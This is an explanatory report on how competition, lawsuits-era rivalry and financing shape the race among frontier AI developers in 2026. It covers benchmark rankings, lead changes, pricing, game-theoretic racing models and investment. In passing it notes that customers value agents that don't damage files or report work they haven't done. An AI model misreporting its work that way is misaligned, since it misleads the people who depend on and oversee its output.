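# Competition among frontier AI developers: how lawsuits and financing shape the race for capabilities

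## Who is competing, and how close are they?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In December 2026, about ten companies fit that description or come close to it, six of them American and four Chinese. They sell similar products to the same customers, buy chips from the same few suppliers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Large technology firms, investors and governments back them, and they have recently begun suing one another. A common claim is that this rivalry makes developers careless, because a competitor may release a model first while a company stops to test its own. The strength of that claim depends partly on who the competitors are and how far a developer would fall behind by waiting a few months.

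### What a frontier developer makes and what it needs

The product is a large language model, a program that contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To set these numbers, the developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. The finished model can answer questions, write software and, as an "agent", work through a long job with little supervision.

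Most of the leading developers keep their parameters private and sell access. Individuals subscribe to a service such as ChatGPT, while businesses connect their own software to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the parameters are published. The developer earns nothing from a customer who runs the model outside the developer's own service.

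A developer needs compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models), researchers, data and money to make its next model. Money buys the other three, but this takes time, and results don't improve in fixed proportion to spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That is about fifty times its estimate for V4-Pro, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026 and which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but a difference that large still suggests that nine months of improvements in methods and data can replace a great deal of compute, at least for a developer that isn't the first to reach that level of capability.

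### The main competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI are independent companies with no older business to support them. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mostly to businesses and programmers. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described it as a safety-conscious, ad-free alternative whose coding tool, Claude Code, had become a breakout hit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its shares have traded publicly since November 2026.

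OpenAI created the mass market for these systems when it released ChatGPT in 2022. It has pursued scale through free access, advertising and very heavy spending on infrastructure, and more recently it has tried to win Anthropic's business customers. It is still private and plans to go public in 2027.

Google develops its Gemini models in its Google DeepMind division and can fund them from search advertising and its other businesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is in a similar position with its Muse models. Amazon can draw on its retail and cloud computing businesses, and released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, has been part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since a merger early in 2026. Investors who want a stake in Grok must therefore invest in SpaceX as a whole, which is mostly a space business.

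The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud group with ample income from its other businesses, while the other three are much smaller firms built around AI. These four developers matter to the American companies chiefly because they give away models that are close in capability to the ones the American companies sell. Some also have state support.

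How a developer can respond to a bad year depends partly on whether it is independent or a division of a larger company. Google and Meta can fund an unprofitable model for a long time if their managers choose to. Anthropic and OpenAI have to persuade customers or investors to keep paying, so they have a more immediate reason to care about their rankings.

### Who is ahead depends on the test

Several outside organisations publish such rankings. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) built the fifth version of its Intelligence Index from nine tests, giving a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Private questions or held-out answers account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on one scale. The consultancy SemiAnalysis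 has its own test, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe it as 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and biology.

Revenue is another measure, though an imprecise one. The usual figure is annualised revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year, so a company that took in $4 billion last month would report $48 billion. The period can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI would not disclose how it calculates its figure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). The table's figure for Anthropic comes from analysts at SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Neither company's figure comes from audited accounts.

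The last rows concern open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the day a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score. Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measure | Leader | Others | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
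| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) 62; Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) 60; Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) 59 | November 17 | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both 169 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) 168; Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, both 166 | October 23 | Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra | Order of the others not given here | November 26 | Kan and colleagues |
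| Annualised revenue | Anthropic, above $65 billion (August) | OpenAI, about $50 billion (end of November) | August and November | Cloutier and colleagues; Forlini |
| Lag of open-weight models, all subjects | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), 93 days | Ergo (Amazon), 177 days | December 3 | Raschka |
| Lag of open-weight models, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), 6–7 months | | October | Barry |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few points of one another on both general indices. The testers disagree on the order, but they all find OpenAI weaker at coding. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a five-point gain overall and none on its separate coding index. The preceding model had the same weakness. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software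 engineering*, gave it a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. The three organisations used different tests, so the weakness is probably real, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding.

Other disagreements reflect the tests more than the models. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model five points behind Fable 5.1. Later that month, Artificial Analysis upgraded one test in its index and added another, and the two models tied at 53. The next revision, in October, widened the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored barely half as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of very hard academic questions, but it beat every other model in the index on one of the coding tests. A buyer or journalist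 could therefore cite accurate scores to support almost any account of how far behind the Chinese developers are.

A high rank does not guarantee sales either. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites. The report attributed this partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2, the model that Artificial Analysis ranks second in the world. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was meanwhile gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. Open-weight models now have a substantial market of their own. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one company that runs such models for customers, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what passed through OpenAI's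 interface for programmers at the end of March, though the dates differ and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT.

### How often the lead changes

Frontier developers no longer hold long leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1 into the spring of 2025, lasted a little over three months.

The number of times the lead has changed since then depends on whether the costly "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models are counted. In July 2025 Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's o3, and in August OpenAI took the sole lead with GPT-5. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI's table of scores shows only two changes if the Pro versions are included. Google took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI regained it 23 days later. Without the Pro versions there were five changes, with Anthropic leading for one week in April and again from June. OpenAI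 led in September 2026, and by late October it shared first place with Anthropic.

Many of these margins are too small to mean much. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with uncertainty ranges of about 158 to 170 for both. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's 0.3 points higher, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported Anthropic's in the lead, though the testers had not yet finished evaluating OpenAI's. It is safer to say that Anthropic and OpenAI have shared the lead for most of the past year, with Google close behind and sometimes level.

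The rest of the field is more spread out. By Raschka's method, applied to Epoch AI's scores, Meta's Muse Spark was about four months behind the best public model when it was released in April 2026. Grok 4.3 Beta, released nine days later, matched a level that GPT-5 had passed more than eight months earlier. xAI had gone from level with the leader to eight months behind in only nine months. Both companies have had time to release newer models since, and by September a later Muse Spark was five points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index.

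### What three months is worth

A lag in months means little without knowing how fast models are improving. The best-known rate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives a large set of tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to models, and records how long the people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

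If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a developer that is *m* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2 raised to the power *m*/3.6. For a three-month lag the factor is about 1.8, so when the leader's model succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, the follower's succeeds half the time on tasks of about five and a half hours. Amazon's lag of 177 days corresponds to a factor of 3, and the lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity to a factor between 3 and 4.

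*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, which would keep the three-month factor between about 1.7 and 1.9. The horizon estimates were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every model's horizon equally doesn't affect a comparison between two models.

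The choice of task still matters. METR's trend is based on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to improve at through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, probably for the same reason. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard expected of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

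Naam (2026) makes this point most forcefully in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared time horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about real work inside the companies, and found that the benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. Those estimates were extrapolated from Epoch AI's index rather than measured by METR, so part of the discrepancy may come from the extrapolation. Even a much smaller discrepancy would matter, because a developer three months behind on checkable coding tasks might be level, or further behind, on the messier work that customers and researchers need done.

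A 1.8-fold difference in time horizon is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. The model with the longer time horizon can do longer tasks, but nobody knows whether it is 1.8 times as useful, or whether it can do a job that the weaker model cannot do at all.

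All of these lags compare public models. Raschka cautions that the proprietary developers may have reached a given score earlier in private, in which case the open-weight models are further behind than they look. His lags also grow by a day every day until a new model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

### How they compete from week to week

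Releases come in clusters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four major models between November 13 and December 11, 2025. Claude Fable 5.1 appeared on September 1, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed about two days later. Companies may time releases to draw attention away from a rival, but developers that each release a new flagship every month or two will also overlap fairly often by chance, and which happened is not clear from the dates alone. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under nine months, with four numbered versions in between. At that pace, a developer that spends an extra month on testing can miss its whole period in the lead.

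Prices change nearly as fast, and they sometimes rise. OpenAI reportedly cut prices in June 2026. By early September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI then priced GPT-6 Astra at two and a half times as much. In November it released the better GPT-6.2 Astra for 20% less, at $8 and $40. The cheaper Sol line fell to $2 and $10 over the same autumn, while its scores rose.

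List prices are a poor guide to what customers pay, though, because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. In October, Artificial Analysis paid $10.04 per task to run Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored three points lower. For many customers, those three points are not worth eight times the money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had already reported that some companies were having second thoughts about their AI bills and looking at cheaper models. Open-weight models add to the price pressure on the leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper to use. A developer that cannot win on price has to stay visibly ahead on quality, and because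 leads are so short, it has to renew that lead several times a year.

Hiring is harder to see from outside, but one report suggests how valuable researchers' knowledge can be to competitors. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". A researcher who changes employers takes some of the same knowledge with them. Hiring the right twenty people may save a company months of experiments, which helps explain why followers stay so close even when the leaders publish little.

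Access to compute limits everything else. It determines how many experiments a developer can run, how soon it can train its next model and, increasingly, how well its current model performs. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs ten times as much. A developer short of chips must therefore limit use of its model's highest settings, charge more for them, or take capacity away from research. Some developers must rely on a competitor for compute. Axios described an industry in which rivals are also each other's customers, suppliers and partners, even as the competition between them turns vicious.

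## Why might rivalry make a developer hurry?

When frontier developers have only short leads over one another, each has a reason to test its models less before release. But each also has reasons to test more, because customers abandon unreliable products and a serious accident could ruin the company responsible. OpenAI expressed concern early on, in its Charter, about development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes.

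Economists and political scientists have built simple models of this choice. These models can show which facts would make a developer hurry and how much a change in those facts would matter. They cannot show how dangerous AI is, because the modellers assume a level of danger.

### A race with a single winner

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

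A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For a company, enmity measures how much of the prize it loses when a competitor wins, and need not involve any dislike.

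Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. Its limit comes from the follower, which can overtake by cutting corners:

1. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*.
2. To overtake, the follower has to make up the difference in capability by taking fewer precautions. Its own safety must be just under *s* − *D*, so it can expect almost *s* − *D*.
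3. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.
4. The leader can raise its safety as far as *D*/*e* before the follower has any reason to overtake. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

The leader thus chooses *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*), which matches the result in the paper. The follower chooses 1 − *e* times the leader's safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the same two values as a special case of a more general model.

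| Leader's advantage, *D* | Enmity, *e* | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows. Only the size of the lead and how bad it is to lose differ, and those differences are enough to lower the chance of disaster from 80% to zero.

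Nobody has measured *D* or *e* for real developers. Converting a lead in months into *D* requires knowing how long complete safety would take. A three-month lead gives a *D* of 0.2 if complete safety would take fifteen months, but 0.5 if it would take six, in which case the leader can be much more careful. The harm that competition does therefore depends largely on how technically difficult it is to make AI safe.

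Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens with more teams and with different amounts of information. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
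| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

More surprisingly, knowing where it stands in the race can give a team more reason to cut corners on safety. A team that doesn't know can't tell whether cutting corners would decide the outcome. But once two teams learn that they are nearly level, each knows that a small sacrifice of safety could be enough to win. Public rankings of AI models put developers in roughly this position, at least for the models they have released.

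### Luck, second prizes and further rounds

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number *m*, called decisiveness, which sets how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning. A team ahead by 0.1 wins about 73% of the time when *m* is 10 but only about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, an improvement too small to justify risking a disaster. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In one set of examples, knowing a rival's capability also made the race more dangerous, but only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, it made the race safer on balance by showing weak teams that they had little to gain from racing.

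Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The historical cases in the paper concern states rather than companies, and they were chosen to illustrate the authors' theoretical model, so they don't test it. But a developer that hears exaggerated rumours about a competitor's unreleased AI model could make the same mistake.

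The AI market doesn't look very decisive now, since several developers with nearly equal models all have paying customers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead rather than reach a finish line. They think this still rewards speed, especially when the gaps are small. But a perpetual race makes any single defeat matter less, which means a lower *e* in the first model.

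Some people expect the race to become much more decisive. If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Askell and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one company suddenly has a system years ahead of everyone else's. Under the standard theory of investment, companies should be patient when mistakes are costly and can't be undone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the argument that a winner-takes-all prize removes this reason to wait, because a company that comes second has nothing left to protect. How much a developer hurries may therefore depend more on the market it expects in a few years than on its current market.

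Second place also matters because a developer that is a few months behind can still release a dangerous AI model, whereas the original model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both teams contribute to the danger, the teams took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but got less of the benefit.

A race with many rounds can also change who takes the risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. If the follower is far behind or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. If it badly wants to win and has a reasonable chance, it risks deploying technology it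 barely understands. In that case the danger falls as it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely.

Under Armstrong and colleagues' model, the concern would be the two leaders when they are close, while under Stafford and colleagues' model it is a capable and frustrated follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the second concern, because players who were behind in its experiment made more unsafe choices. An idealised game is weak evidence about a company with lawyers and a board, but it does suggest that people feel tempted to act less safely when they are behind.

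### When safety does not slow a team down

All these models assume that safety work slows development, which is only partly true. A model that follows instructions and doesn't invent results is both safer and easier to sell, so a developer would do some safety work anyway. Askell and colleagues need to assume only that a dollar spent on safety speeds up development less than a dollar spent elsewhere. The *s* in the racing model is best read as the precautions a developer wouldn't take for commercial reasons alone, such as a delay to look for rare but very harmful behavior.

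Making a technology safer can encourage people to take more risks with it. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, both sides deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt, and both wait if it is above about 20%. An improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would lead both sides to deploy, and could leave everyone worse off. A larger improvement would not have this drawback, because once both sides are deploying, further safety gains reduce the danger.

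### Leaders who slow down and followers who give up

Economists had studied similar contests for decades before anyone applied that research to AI. In a patent race, several firms spend money on research, and the first to make the discovery gets the patent. In early models each firm chose its spending once, while later models let firms watch one another's progress and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, name three behaviors that economists have studied in these later models: leaders pre-empt their rivals, followers leapfrog leaders, and followers who are too far behind become discouraged.

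Discouragement could make a race safer, because a follower that sees little chance of winning stops spending, leaving the leader with no rival to stay ahead of. Askell and colleagues cite work showing that perpetual research races tend to end with one firm in permanent control, and that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. But they also cite results showing that a monopolist may outspend a newcomer to keep it out, and that under some conditions followers invest heavily to catch up.

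AI developers that trail the leader have had little reason to be discouraged so far. When a follower can catch up as cheaply as DeepSeek did, it has good reason to keep competing, and the leader can't relax.

Patent-race models also leave out disasters. The usual harm in them is wasted money, because several firms pay for the same discovery. Fudenberg and Koh add a possible disaster that would end the profits of both firms in their model. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a sprint, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. The disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge.

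When the danger is low enough, the firms race. When it is high enough, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down earns 0.3448 times its initial rate of profit if it races and 0.3396 times if it lets the rival catch up first, so racing is better by only 1.5%. If the leader expected the rival to slow down once it caught up, it would wait.

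A firm may also hold back for selfish reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies sometimes delay a release to learn from their competitors' experiments. The advantage of being first has to be fairly large to outweigh the benefit of seeing competitors' mistakes before releasing.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

A developer could hurry even without a prize for coming first, because it would rather have its profits sooner and because much of the danger falls on others. Gan (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He considers three developers as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. For each developer, he asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before the developer would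 accept it.

If a single rule bound all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, but a racing developer requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from danger that the developer doesn't count because it falls on its rivals, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two others would win 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

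These figures should not be read as estimates. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half of their compute into research, so the model can't show whether the contest is really why they race. It does show that impatience and shared danger would be far too weak to explain such a pace on their own. The model's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed also comes from an outside scenario. The share of the extra risk from racing that is attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of that risk, but if developers already count all the danger that their own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39%.

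In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from customers before the race ends, so an accident or a bad product along the way can't reduce their sales. The model therefore leaves out much of the argument that competition makes companies careful.

### Why competition might make developers careful

Competition is normal in industries whose products can kill people, and Askell and colleagues explain why it doesn't normally lead to a race to the bottom. Customers who know that a product is unsafe will refuse to buy it or will pay less for it. An accident damages the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits and new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should take all of this into account.

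Much of this applies to AI. A business that lets an agent work unsupervised for several hours will pay more for a model that doesn't damage files or report work it hasn't done. Dissatisfied customers can move to another developer whose model is almost as good. Competitors have the skill to find faults in one another's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. A monopolist would face much less of this pressure. Askell and colleagues accept that a company that expected to have the market to itself would have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly, though it would still have some.

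Several models include the possibility that a careless developer harms itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that affects only them, and the risk grows each time they skip precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out and stop buying the product.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives numbers for a similar game. If both developers are always safe, each expects 59 points. A developer that is always unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback that would wipe out everything. Mutual safety is stable only if the chance of that setback is at least 51.5%, since 48.5% of 121.6 is 59. Above 92%, mutual safety is the only stable outcome. Between those two thresholds,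 the developers can get stuck in either safe or unsafe development. The points are arbitrary, but the calculation shows that if winning brings twice what a careful developer would earn anyway, a developer's own loss from a setback has to be large and fairly certain to deter unsafe development.

Companies also pursue goals other than profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, assume that companies seek only profit in order to analyse a pessimistic case. They note that employees care about the effects of their work, and that motives other than profit usually favour more care.

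The argument is weaker for some kinds of harm. Customers can only punish faults they can see, and even experts find it hard to judge the safety of a large neural network. Customers may also care less about harm to other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. If a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, the company has no financial reason to worry about the excess. Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure together make them pay for safety failures. The comparison therefore supports strong rules at least as much as competition.

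Competition should do the most to reduce frequent, visible faults that annoy the buyer, such as bad code, and the least to prevent rare disasters that mostly harm other people. It could easily make AI models more reliable in daily use while making a catastrophe more likely.

### Should a careful developer stay at the frontier?

Some people who take these dangers seriously argue that they should build frontier models themselves, because the race will go on without them and it is better to have careful people near the front. A leading developer can study the most capable models, show that a company can take precautions and still succeed commercially, and speak with authority when governments write rules. If it slows down alone, it may lose customers and influence to a less careful company. Gan cites this fear of losing commercial leadership as an industry objection to proposals for restraint.

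Even a careful developer adds a competitor to the race. Gan's model gives a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But it finds that a cautious public-sector entrant can help in some circumstances, so the effect of a new developer also depends on how it behaves.

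The racing model also suggests that one developer's restraint can reduce risk even if the others don't join in. When *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 0.8. If the leader then makes a binding promise to be completely safe, the follower, which had been cutting corners only because the leader was hard to beat, can win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster drops to about 0.2.

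This result holds only if the follower believes the promise and cares about avoiding a disaster as much as the leader does. There must also be no third team close behind, or the remaining two will race each other. In Gan's model, which has three developers, if one holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller than if all three held back. The case for a careful developer staying at the frontier is therefore strongest if the others would be reckless even without pressure, and weakest if they are hurrying largely because of that developer.

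### What money, ownership and liability could change

Money mainly changes the advantage, *D*, because it buys the compute and researchers that make up a team's capability. The effect depends on who receives it. If *e* is 0.4 and investors give a follower enough to cut the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 0.5. The same money given to the leader would do no harm in this model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when every firm receives more money, powerful AI always arrives sooner, but the risk can go up or down depending on the size of the market.

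Shared ownership can reduce enmity, because a follower that owns part of the leader gets something when the leader wins and so has less reason to gamble. A 30% stake lowers *e* from 1 to 0.7 for a follower that would otherwise get nothing from losing. With *D* = 0.2, the chance of disaster then falls from 0.80 to 0.71, a modest reduction for such a large stake. A windfall clause, in which all developers promise to give away most of any enormous profits, could have a similar effect by making victory less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study such a promise.

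Liability makes the company that causes an accident pay for it. In the original model, a disaster leaves every team with 0, whoever caused it. Suppose that the responsible team also has to pay an amount equal to the prize. With *e* = 1, a follower gets nothing from losing, so it will now overtake only if its own AI is more likely to work than to fail, which means its safety must be above 0.5. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then be as safe as 0.7 without losing, and the chance of disaster falls from 0.8 to 0.3. This improvement is far larger than the one from the 30% stake, but it requires the company to still be able to pay after the accident.

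## Who pays for the race, and on what terms?

Funding comes with conditions that are missing from the racing models, where money only makes a developer more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion from investors and promised several times that amount to suppliers of compute. Some of those suppliers own shares in the developers and sell competing AI models. These arrangements affect how much a developer loses by delaying a model and which developers could keep operating if investors lost confidence.

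### Private investors, profits and bonds

In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to chosen investors at an agreed price. The valuation usually quoted is what the whole company would be worth at that price, including the new cash. The new investors' share of the company is the money raised divided by this valuation.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), so the new investors received about 14% of the company. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself in February, raising $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in a round that *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists as led by the investment firm Coatue and GIC, a Singaporean state fund. In late May it sold under 7% for more than twice as much money, raising $65 billion at $965 billion. A higher valuation means that existing owners give up less of the company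 to buy the same amount of compute, so a developer has a reason to release an impressive model before a funding round.

By autumn, investors were less keen on OpenAI. It cut its target for a further round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. In early December it was still struggling to close the round despite also lowering its asking valuation, according to a *Financial Times* report that Forlini cites. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion by going public.

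Google and Meta don't depend on funding rounds. Their annual accounts show 2025 profits of about $132 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about $60 billion for Meta, mostly from advertising. They also borrow by selling bonds, and Meta raised $30 billion this way in October 2025. Bondholders will lend to Meta because its advertising income can cover the fixed interest and repay the loan, even if its AI models never make a profit.

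### Income, losses and cash

Anthropic now comes close to covering its costs. It spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion, compute and infrastructure costs of $9.86 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes these third-quarter figures from the company's amended S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

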